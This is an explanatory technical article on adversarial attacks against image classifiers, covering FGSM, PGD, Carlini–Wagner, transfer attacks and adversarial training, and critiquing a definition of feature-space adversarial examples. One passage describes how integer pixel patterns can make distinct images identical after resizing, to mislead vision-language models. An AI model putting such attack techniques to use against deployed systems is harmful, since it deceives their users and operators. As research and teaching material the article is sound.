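# Adversarial attacks in feature space and pixel space, and defences that block perturbations inside the network

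## Pixel space, feature space and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "car" or "ostrich". The attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel only slightly. Each layer of the network converts the image into a new list of numbers, and two images that are close together as pixels can be far apart in those lists, or the reverse. Some researchers therefore measure and limit attacks inside the network, and some also try to defend it there by removing small disturbances between layers.

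### Layers, activations and the cut

A greyscale image of h by w pixels enters the network as a list of h × w numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white); a colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Pixel space is the set of all such lists. The first layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a non-linear function to each result, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole network as a chain of such layers. The chain ends with one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The label is the class with the highest probability.

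An activation is one of the numbers that a layer outputs. For example, if an image has three pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80), and a unit has weights (1, −2, 1) and bias 0.10, the unit's activation is 0.20 − 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.10. Real layers have thousands of units, and their activations together form the layer's representation of the image.

A network can be cut after any layer. The layers up to the cut form the feature map T, the layers after it form the classifier head f, and the whole network is f(T(x)). Feature space is the set of possible activations at the cut. This notation comes from *Generalized Adversarial Examples* (Shen, Chen and Wang, 2020), which attacks the activations between the main blocks of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, but places its defence much earlier, after the first convolution. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against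 Adversarial Examples* (2016) puts the cut just before the last fully connected layer. A network's feature space therefore depends on the chosen layer, and a claim that holds at one layer may fail at another.

### Distance between two images

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. Two measures of its size are common. The ℓ₂ distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest single change. If x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80) becomes (0.23, 0.50, 0.76), then δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04), the ℓ₂ distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.04. If all three values rise by 0.04 instead, the ℓ∞ distance is still 0.04, but the ℓ₂ distance grows to about 0.07. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.04 gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 15.5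 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.04.

Neither measure shows how much a perturbation changes an activation. If all three pixels rise by 0.04, to (0.24, 0.54, 0.84), the unit above still outputs 0.10. If the outer two rise by 0.04 and the middle one falls by 0.04, to (0.24, 0.46, 0.84), it outputs 0.26. The two perturbations have the same ℓ₂ size and the same ℓ∞ size. The measures also don't match human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner use them because earlier work did, and concede that no distance measure perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

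### The usual definition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the problem its standard form. For an image x and a wrong label t, find the smallest perturbation that produces t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(T(x + δ)) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified neighbour that was hard to tell from the original by eye. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the handwritten digits in MNIST almost unreadable but still left accuracy at 51%, while perturbations of about 0.06 designed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero.

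Many later papers instead fix a limit ε on the size of δ and look for the perturbation within it that does the most damage. An attack is targeted if it has to produce a chosen label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Both versions of the problem assume that a small enough change in pixels cannot change what people see in the picture.

### How attacks use gradients

Attackers can use the same gradient calculation that trains the network. In the forward pass, the network computes its layers in order, from pixels to scores, and a loss function L turns the scores and the true label into a single number, which is large when the true label gets a low probability. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and applies the chain rule at each one. This gives the gradient for each quantity along the way, which is how fast the loss would change if that quantity changed a little. Training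 uses the gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed, continues the calculation back to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The backward pass goes through f first and then T, so any operation at the cut whose derivative is zero, such as rounding, makes the gradient at the pixels zero, even if many misclassified inputs remain. Researchers call this gradient masking.

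The attack that needs the least computation takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The new image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), so each pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss rises with the activation of the three-pixel unit, the signs are (+, −, +), the same perturbation that raised the activation from 0.10 to 0.26. Goodfellow et al. argue that the method works because these small changes add up. In a unit with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift the result by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

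Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. It usually starts from a random point within the permitted distance from x, and if a step takes the image outside that distance, it moves the image back inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. This conjecture is based on experiments on their own networks and depends on the gradients carrying useful information.

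Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) goes back to searching for the smallest perturbation. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target class's score, and a binary search finds the smallest constant c for which the attack succeeds. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on another network's softened output probabilities. Their attack succeeded against this defence every time, compared with 0.5% of the time for earlier attacks.

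### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need gradients, so in their plain form they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attackers, who have neither, into those who can query the network for its scores, those who can query it only for its labels, and those who can't query it at all. Without queries, the attacker makes adversarial examples on their own surrogate network and hopes that they also work on the victim network.

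This last method, the transfer attack, works because networks share some of their errors. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one MNIST classifier, other classifiers misclassified between 2% and 87% of them. Transfer rates still vary widely. Wang and colleagues ran an iterated FGSM on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the resulting examples. VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, misclassified only 7.5%. A refined variant called GRA raised the transformer's figure to 46.3%, so the 7.5% had more to do with the weakness of the attack than with the strength of the transformer.

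White-box attacks are the better test of a defence, even though many real attackers cannot see a system's internals. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, schemes that fail white-box tests also tend to fail black-box ones. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) instead tests transfer attacks, because it considers white-box attacks largely unrealistic when deployed systems rarely expose their internals.

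### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The best-established defence puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer perturbs the current batch of images to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise, over the weights, the average over the data of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all permitted δ,

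with y the true label. The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks trained this way adapt to FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and show no robustness to PGD. They trained against PGD instead. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, still describe adversarial training as the leading defence, and report an awkward side effect: perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks than those made on ordinary ones.

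Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit. Both parts of the statement are needed. Here is a single network from Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Attack | Where the attacker got the gradients | Accuracy |
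|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

These results are from 2017 and don't show how today's best networks would perform, but their spread shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. Someone who had run only the attack in the last row would have concluded that perturbations within the limit barely reduced the network's accuracy. An attack can only give an upper bound on a network's true robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out, and a lower bound requires a proof.

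### Three meanings of "feature space"

"Feature space" has a different meaning in malware detection. A detector for Android apps works on a vector of hand-chosen features that a program extracts from the app's file, and feature space is the space of those vectors. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that the extraction usually has no inverse and no derivative, so an attacker who has found a vector that fools the detector may have no way to turn it into a file. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) adds that the file, if it exists, may no longer run. Image models take pixels directly as input, which is why *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, classes FGSM and PGD as "feature-space attacks", although the image literature calls them pixel-space attacks.

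Work on image generators sometimes uses "feature space" to mean the space of a generator's latent codes. An encoder compresses a picture into a short latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode an image with part of the Stable Diffusion image generator, change the code until the decoded picture raises a surrogate classifier's loss, and penalise pixel changes above 16/255 without forbidding them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a vision transformer misclassified 71.3% of the resulting images. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) uses the phrase "latent (feature) space" for a generator's code. But the code comes from the generator, not the classifier under attack, so two images with similar codes may still be far apart in T(x).

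"Feature space" without a qualifier will mean the hidden activations of the classifier itself. Pierazzi and colleagues' formal definition can also cover these. They note that a network's layers have no inverse either, but are differentiable, so an attacker can follow a gradient from the features back to the pixels.

### Moving the limit from x to T(x)

Szegedy and colleagues limit ‖δ‖, the change in pixels. Shen and colleagues propose limiting ‖T(x + δ) − T(x)‖, the change in features, instead. They define a generalised adversarial example as a misclassified input that meets this limit and keeps its true label. They argue that people recognise images in pixel space, while machines recognise them in feature space. The claim about machines is sounder than the one about people, because f receives only T(x), whereas nobody compares pictures pixel by pixel.

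If the attacker's limit is set on T(x) instead of x, the pixels may change a lot. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes attacks that alter an image's style, such as its colours or the sharpness of its outlines. They move the pixels much further than ordinary attacks do, while the distances in feature space are similar or even smaller. Without a limit on pixels, an attack may also change the true label. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), which also drops that limit, relies on human raters to confirm what its images show. A small distance in feature space is a poor substitute for the raters. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that computer-vision researchers often use distance between network features to approximate perceived distance, and that adversarial examples undermine this practice because images that look identical can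 get very different representations.

If T(x + δ) is very close to T(x), the head f receives almost the same input as before, so its answer can change only if x was already near a class boundary or f is very sensitive to small changes. A defender might hope to prevent such changes by removing small differences before they reach f. Whether that works depends on how small the differences still are at the cut. In the three-pixel example, a single unit had already turned a change of 0.04 into one of 0.16.

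## The definition of a generalised adversarial example

Shen and colleagues published their paper in November 2020 and later revised it. The definition of a generalised adversarial example appears only in the first version, where a misclassified input has to obey two rules to qualify. Under the first rule, the perturbation must not change the image's "objective reality", which means its true label. Their example is a picture of the letter F. A few extra pixels turn it into an E, and a network that then answers "E" has made no mistake. Under the second, the change must be imperceptible to the machine, which Shen and colleagues take to mean that it is small in feature space. They write the definition as

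minimise ‖T(x) − T(x + δ)‖ subject to f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y,

where y is the true label of x.

The formula is less strict than the verbal definition. It leaves out the rule about the true label, so the F that became an E satisfies it, because the network outputs "E" while y is still "F". Only a person looking at the picture can rule that case out. The formula also sets no limit on the distance. It picks the nearest misclassified input, however far away that is, so a usable definition needs an upper bound η on the feature distance. If the network already misclassifies x, then δ = 0 is a solution, so x has to be an image that the network classifies correctly.

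Suppose, for example, that T outputs two activations, and that the head f outputs "F" if the first is larger and "P" otherwise. An image of an F has the features (2, 1). The nearest point where f outputs "P" is (1.5, 1.5), at an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.71. If η is 0.5, this image has no generalised adversarial examples, whatever the attacker does to the pixels. If η is 1, it may have some, if an image with suitable features exists and still shows an F.

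If a feature change alters the answer, the head has responded to it, so "imperceptible to the machine" is an odd description. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* also splits the classifier into features and head. It uses the term "boundary points" for inputs that are close in the classifier's feature space but get different answers, and treats them as rare exceptions. Its definition of an adversarial example instead measures closeness in the feature space of an "oracle", the decision process that supplies the correct labels. For images, the oracle is usually a group of people.

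The two definitions put adversarial examples in nearly opposite places. In one illustration from the framework, the oracle needs only one feature to tell the classes apart, but the classifier has learned a second, unnecessary one. Changing an image along the second feature can move it across the classifier's boundary. To the oracle, the image barely changes, but it moves comparatively far in the classifier's feature space. The framework's main theorems assume that two inputs within a small distance of each other in the classifier's features get the same answer with probability 1. This amounts to assuming that generalised adversarial examples almost never occur. But a low probability doesn't rule them out, because an attacker searches for such inputs instead of drawing them at random.

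### Three claimed special cases

Shen and colleagues claim that their definition covers ordinary small perturbations, adversarial patches and unrecognisable images.

The claim about small perturbations is correct if the cut comes before the first layer. T is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the formula becomes the standard untargeted problem of minimising ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y. But feature space is then the same as pixel space, so this case doesn't connect ordinary adversarial examples with hidden layers. If the cut comes after a hidden layer, a small δ may move the features a long way, and an ordinary adversarial example may fail the second rule.

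An adversarial patch is a small region of the image in which the attacker can set the pixels to any value. The true label usually stays the same if the patch is small and doesn't cover the object, but nothing keeps the features close to those of the original image. Shen and colleagues search for a patch that moves the features as far as possible. They tested this attack on VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. The patch is a square at a random position and covers a fixed share of the image. At 5%, its side is 50 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. They report that the attack did more damage than an earlier patch attack in most settings. They did not try patches on MNIST or CIFAR-10, because a patch can easily change the true label of such small images.

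Unrecognisable images fit worst. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to make images that mean nothing to people and that networks label as familiar objects with near-certainty. Retraining the networks on these images didn't help much, since a new batch fooled the retrained networks too. Shen and colleagues make such images by starting from random noise or a photograph of a texture, choosing a guide image from ImageNet, and altering the starting image until its features resemble the guide's:

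minimise ‖T(x_guide) − T(x_start + δ)‖.

VGG-19 then assigned the noise images to an ImageNet class with high confidence, and it did the same with most of the textures.

Of the three attacks, only this one makes a feature distance small, but it still doesn't match the definition, whether x is the guide or the noise. If x is the guide, a picture of a dog, then y is "dog". The attack succeeds when the network classifies the noise as "dog", which the constraint f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y forbids. If x is the noise, y has no value, because random noise has no true label. The relevant distance is then from the noise's original features, and the attack has to move away from those to reach the guide's. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that the network in such experiments has no background class with which it could reject the image. A background class would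 give y a value, but the features would still have moved too far.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes an older attack by Sabour and colleagues if the starting image is an ordinary photograph and the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how that attack keeps every pixel change below ε and pulls the hidden features towards those of an image from another class. The pictures that Sabour and colleagues reconstructed from the altered features looked like the other image. The attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) follows the gradient of the feature distance at a chosen layer and accepts any list of activations as its target, even one that doesn't come from a real image. Both attacks try to give two images with different true labels nearly the same features, a pairing that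 the first rule excludes.

### From a small feature change to a large one

The revision contains no definition of generalised adversarial examples. Its general recipe for an attack is

maximise ‖T(x + δ) − T(x)‖ subject to f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y,

which is the old formula with "minimise" replaced by "maximise". Shen and colleagues now conjecture that, as long as the true label stays the same, a perturbation affects the prediction if it changes what the hidden layers represent.

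The definition and the conjecture place the fault in different parts of the network. Under the definition, T maps the two images to nearly identical features, but f gives different outputs for them. Under the conjecture, T moves the altered image's features away from the original's, and f's output may be reasonable for the features it receives. The paper's defence removes small feature changes, so it suits the definition better.

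Part of the conjecture is true of any network whose features determine its output, because a successful perturbation must then change the features. But a larger change does not necessarily do more harm. In the example with two activations, adding 3 to both moves the features from (2, 1) to (5, 4), a distance of about 4.2, and f still outputs "F". Moving them from (2, 1) to (1.4, 1.6), a distance of about 0.85, changes the output to "P". An attacker who maximises only distance may therefore use the whole pixel budget on feature changes that do not affect f's output.

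Shen and colleagues' small-perturbation attack gives some evidence on how often that happens. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖ − α‖T(x + δ) − T(x)‖ subject to f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where α sets how much the feature distance counts against the size of the perturbation. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-19 on ImageNet, with 100 steps for each iterative attack. None of these networks had a defence. The table gives the accuracy that remained, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

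| Images and limit | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW | Feature-distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.49% | 82.39% | 58.38% | 60.52% | 59.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.3 | 88.92% | 42.21% | 0.49% | 36.04% | 3.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 88.92% | 74.30% | 45.86% | 35.95% | 46.69% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 69.60% | 8.00% | 0.50% | 47.97% | 49.07% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack comes within three percentage points of PGD. On ImageNet, it leaves almost half of the images correctly classified, compared with one in 200 for PGD. Shen and colleagues rank it behind only PGD and CW there, but FGSM also beats it by a wide margin, with a single step. Aiming for a large feature change therefore works on small images but did poorly in the only test with large photographs. A likely reason is that PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which passes through f and so favours feature changes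 that affect f's output.

The experiment can't confirm that reason, because the two attacks differ in another way. The feature-distance attack's objective also favours a small δ, which may end up well below ε, whereas PGD can use all of ε. Running PGD with the feature distance in place of the loss, and everything else the same, would separate the two effects. When Shen and colleagues varied α, the attack worked badly with α near zero, improved quickly as α rose, and then levelled off. But with α at zero the objective only shrinks the perturbation, so this comparison only shows that seeking a large feature distance works better than seeking no damage at all.

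The absolute numbers are also doubtful. FGSM with ε = 0.3 left LeNet with 82.39% accuracy on MNIST, although Goodfellow and colleagues had reduced a different network to about 10% with a smaller limit of 0.25. Preprocessing may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues subtract the average pixel value from each image and divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.3081 for MNIST. If they applied ε after that step, 0.3 amounts to about 0.09 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

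Shen and colleagues report that accuracy *rose* under L-BFGS, the optimiser-based attack of Szegedy and colleagues, from 98.49% to 99.72% on MNIST, from 88.92% to 93.61% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.6% to 79.29% on ImageNet. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so an attack that works properly never raises accuracy. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports the same flaw, among others, in the evaluation of Sabre, an unrelated defence. The cause was a bug, and correcting one line of code raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The L-BFGS results suggest that at least one of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' comparison did not run as intended, but they don't prove that the other results are wrong.

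### Definitions with no limit on pixels

Other researchers had already dropped the pixel limit without replacing it with a feature limit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They define it broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, and then classify attackers by what they are allowed to do. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may make only changes that nobody can detect, while the least restricted may use any input. Between these extremes is an attacker who may change a given image in any way that preserves its content. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate the changes.

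Generalised adversarial examples are content-preserving changes like these, with an added limit on the features. The streamer has no reason to respect that limit unless the detection system also monitors its own activations for unusual changes. The limit is therefore useful for studying where in the network an error arises, but a defence that works only within it would not stop most of the changes the streamer could make.

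*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and that the classifier labels differently from them. The definition covers ordinary adversarial examples, which are altered copies of an original image, and also images that a generator makes from scratch. Generated images have no original to take a label from, so five online workers labelled each one and the majority answer was used. For digits, workers could also answer that the image showed no legitimate digit.

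The researchers attacked a certified MNIST classifier, which came with a mathematical proof that perturbations up to ε = 0.1 can succeed on at most 5.8% of images. The classifier misclassified every generated picture they kept, and the workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. That share ranged from 96.3% for pictures meant as an 8 to 57.3% for those meant as a 1. The proof still holds because it covers only small perturbations of existing images, and the generated pictures are not perturbations of that kind.

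*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a stricter test for labels. It proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. An attacker wins with any image that the model confidently gets wrong, if all the human judges agree on what it shows. The model must also correctly classify at least 80% of a set of unaltered images, so that it can't always abstain. Shen and colleagues' noise pictures would be invalid here, since no judge would call them a bird or a bicycle. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) later used "unrestricted" somewhat more narrowly, for large, visible modifications of an existing image that mislead the classifier but not people.

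### One definition for each layer

With the human check added, a consistent version of Shen and colleagues' definition is possible, but it has to name a layer. Let T_k be the first k layers of the network and f_k the rest, and let x be an image that the network classifies correctly. Then x + δ is a generalised adversarial example at layer k, with limit η, if

- people give x and x + δ the same label y,
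- ‖T_k(x + δ) − T_k(x)‖ ≤ η, and
- f_k(T_k(x + δ)) ≠ y.

The definition depends on the layer k at which the network is cut, and k = 0 gives the standard definition. With the cut after the logits, it covers only images for which the network's top two scores were already within √2 · η of each other, because a change of ℓ₂ size η can shrink the gap between two scores by at most that much. Patches meet the definition at layers where they leave the features nearly unchanged, while unrecognisable images do not meet it at any layer.

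The value of η means little without a scale. If the weights and biases of one hidden layer in a ReLU network are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights are divided by 10, the network gives the same output for every image, but all distances at that hidden layer become ten times as large. Comparing η across layers or networks therefore requires expressing it relative to something, such as the typical distance between two images of the same class at that layer.

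An input may meet the definition at one layer but not at another. If layer k + 1 stretches distances by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant, then an example within η of the original at layer k is within L · η of it at layer k + 1. A small distance at layer k + 1 does not guarantee a small distance at layer k, because a layer can give the same output for very different inputs, as a ReLU does for all negative values. An image may therefore be close to the original at a late layer but far from it at an early one, or in its pixels.

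## Why distances in pixels and in features disagree

A single feature map T can magnify one change to its input and almost erase another. Take a map with two inputs and two features:

T(x₁, x₂) = (10·x₁, 0.01·x₂).

Raising x₁ by 0.05 moves the features by 0.5. Raising x₂ by 50 also moves them by 0.5, although the input has changed a thousand times as much. (These inputs are plain numbers, since a pixel between 0 and 1 could not change by 50.) The map is highly sensitive to x₁, meaning that a small change in x₁ moves the features far, and nearly invariant to x₂.

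A limit on the inputs and a limit on the features therefore allow different attacks. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.05 can move the first feature by 0.5 but the second by only 0.0005. An attacker who may move each feature by at most 0.5 can still change x₁ by at most 0.05, but can change x₂ by as much as 50.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

Real feature maps are not this simple, but near any one image a linear map approximates them. Its coefficients form the Jacobian J, a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes with that pixel, and for a small perturbation

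T(x + δ) ≈ T(x) + Jδ.

Any such table has perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, each with a stretching factor called a singular value, ordered so that σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A short step of length t along vᵢ moves the features by σᵢt. A perturbation that combines steps of lengths c₁, c₂, … along these directions moves them by √(σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …). In the two-input map, the singular values are 10 and 0.01.

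The three-pixel unit with weights (1, −2, 1) has the Jacobian (1, −2, 1) wherever its activation is positive. The Jacobian's only non-zero singular value is √6, about 2.45. Raising all three pixels by the same amount has no effect because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the activation stayed at 0.10 when every pixel rose by 0.04. The change (0.04, −0.04, 0.04) has the same length, but it changed the activation by 0.16 because it points close to (1, −2, 1), the direction to which the unit is most sensitive.

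Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two kinds of weakness in a linear classifier. The largest singular value of its weight matrix determines how far a small perturbation can move the output. The smallest singular value, and the directions the matrix maps to zero, determine how much an input can change without moving the output. These quantities are independent for a general matrix, so a defence that lowers the largest singular value does not necessarily change the smallest.

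A network can be invertible and still be unstable under small perturbations. The two-input map is perfectly invertible, since dividing the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.01 recovers the inputs, yet it multiplies changes in x₁ by ten. This resolves an apparent contradiction in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*. Earlier work had shown that the early layers of convolutional networks are largely invertible, meaning that the image can be recovered from the activations, yet adversarial noise makes the same networks unstable. The paper suggests that this is because such noise hardly ever occurs in natural images, but the two findings are compatible without that explanation.

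### Counting dimensions

Before computing its class scores, ResNet-18 reduces the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image to 512 features, a figure cited in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). The Jacobian of these features with respect to the pixels has 512 rows and therefore at most 512 non-zero singular values, so at least 150,016 mutually perpendicular directions in pixel space have no first-order effect on the features.

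These directions are ineffective only to first order, because the Jacobian changes from one image to the next. In a network made of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, T is piecewise linear, so the Jacobian is constant in some region around almost every image. Inside that region, a step along one of the 150,016 ineffective directions does not change the features. But the region may be tiny, and the ineffective directions are different outside it. An attacker who wants to change the image a lot without changing its features therefore has to keep recomputing these directions.

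Counting dimensions doesn't show whether the first convolution discards any changes to the image. In ResNet-18, that layer outputs 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers, more than five times as many as the image contains. Its Jacobian could have 150,528 non-zero singular values, in which case every change to the image would affect the output, or it could have far fewer. If all 64 filters were identical, the output would be just as long but would contain only 12,544 different numbers, and at least 137,984 directions would have no effect. Finding out requires examining the actual weights. Shen and colleagues' defence sits right after this convolution, so counting alone can't support the argument that the network has already discarded most of what an attacker does to the pixels, although that argument is strong for the last layer.

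Nor does the count limit sensitivity. The 512 directions that do have an effect may have very large singular values.

### What the layers discard

Some of the invariance comes from the operations themselves. A ReLU turns both −0.3 and −2 into zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a block, so if the values are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the last three can change without affecting the output as long as they stay below 0.9. Average pooling keeps only the mean, so a rise in one value cancels an equal fall in another. Normalisation that subtracts each image's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation removes overall changes in brightness or contrast. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it only shifts and rescales values, and loses no information unless one of its scale factors is zero.

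*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two inputs produce the same activations at one stage of a feedforward network, they also do so at every later stage. Later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer discarded. This holds only when the activations match exactly. If they differ slightly, a later layer with a large singular value in the direction of the difference can amplify it.

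Two different images can become identical even before the first layer, because many systems shrink an image before they process it. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, exploited this in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The usual software for shrinking images multiplies pixels by whole-number weights and adds up the results, so certain whole-number patterns can be added to an image without changing those sums. When bicubic resizing, a common method, halves an image's size, one such pattern is (1, −3, 3, −1), added to four neighbouring pixels in a row. The researchers multiplied this pattern to raise its contrast and repeated it over several rows to draw a visible mark. In one pair, the first image has three marks and the second has two, so the correct answers to "how many?" differ, but the resized images are bit-for-bit identical.

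All 45 pairs built for three models matched exactly, and none of the 147 control pairs did. The models' output scores could also be compared for 18 of the 45 pairs, and the difference was zero each time. None of the 72 candidates built from approximate patterns matched. These patterns were made by calculating ineffective directions with ordinary fractions and rounding to whole pixel values, and about 1% of the resized values still differed.

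The method works for the 17 of 20 resizing configurations that shrink the image by a whole-number factor, and provably fails for the other three. Natural images are rarely a suitable size. Even after the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to fit, only 48 gave a matching pair, and the mark was clearly legible in only eight of those.

### How small a feature change can cause an error

If T(x + δ) = T(x), the head f gives the same output for both inputs. A network that classified x correctly can then misclassify x + δ only if the true label has changed. The definition of a generalised adversarial example requires the true label to stay the same, so no such example can exist at a feature distance of exactly zero.

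A synthetic task that Jacobsen and colleagues analysed in 2019 shows both possible errors. Points lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It computes the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, yet it is almost always right on test data. An attacker can start on the inner sphere and increase the ten unused coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The features and the answer stay the same, but the answer is now wrong. An attacker can also start on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 used coordinates and enlarge the other ten so that the point stays on the outer sphere. This changes the features and flips the answer, although the true label is the same. Each attack works from only one of the spheres, so a test that used only one attack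 would miss the other error.

For errors that keep the true label, the features have to move, and at the last layer one can calculate by how much. Let h be the list of features there. A linear head gives class c the score z_c = w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. Let m = z_y − z_j be the margin by which the true class y beats another class j. If the features change by Δh, the margin becomes

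m + (w_y − w_j)·Δh.

The last term can't be larger in size than ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖Δh‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For class j to catch up, the change must therefore satisfy

‖Δh‖ ≥ m / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The smallest change that reaches the boundary between the two classes points along w_j − w_y. An untargeted attacker picks whichever class j has the lowest threshold. In the earlier example with features (2, 1), the head compared the two features, so the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the margin is 1, and the threshold is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, as before.

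If the feature limit η is below this threshold for every other class, the image has no generalised adversarial examples at the last layer, however the attacker changes the pixels. Every successful attack on such an image, even one that nobody can see, causes a change larger than η at h.

The threshold, the smallest feature change that causes an error, can be much lower at an earlier cut because the layers in between may stretch the change. If m = 6 and ‖w_y − w_j‖ = 2, the last layer's features must move by at least 3. If the layers between the cut and h can stretch a change up to a hundredfold, a change of 0.03 at the cut may be enough. Lipschitz certificates, which are proofs of robustness, use upper limits on this stretching. When the cut is before the first layer, the threshold is the size of the smallest ordinary adversarial perturbation.

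### Different pictures with the same features

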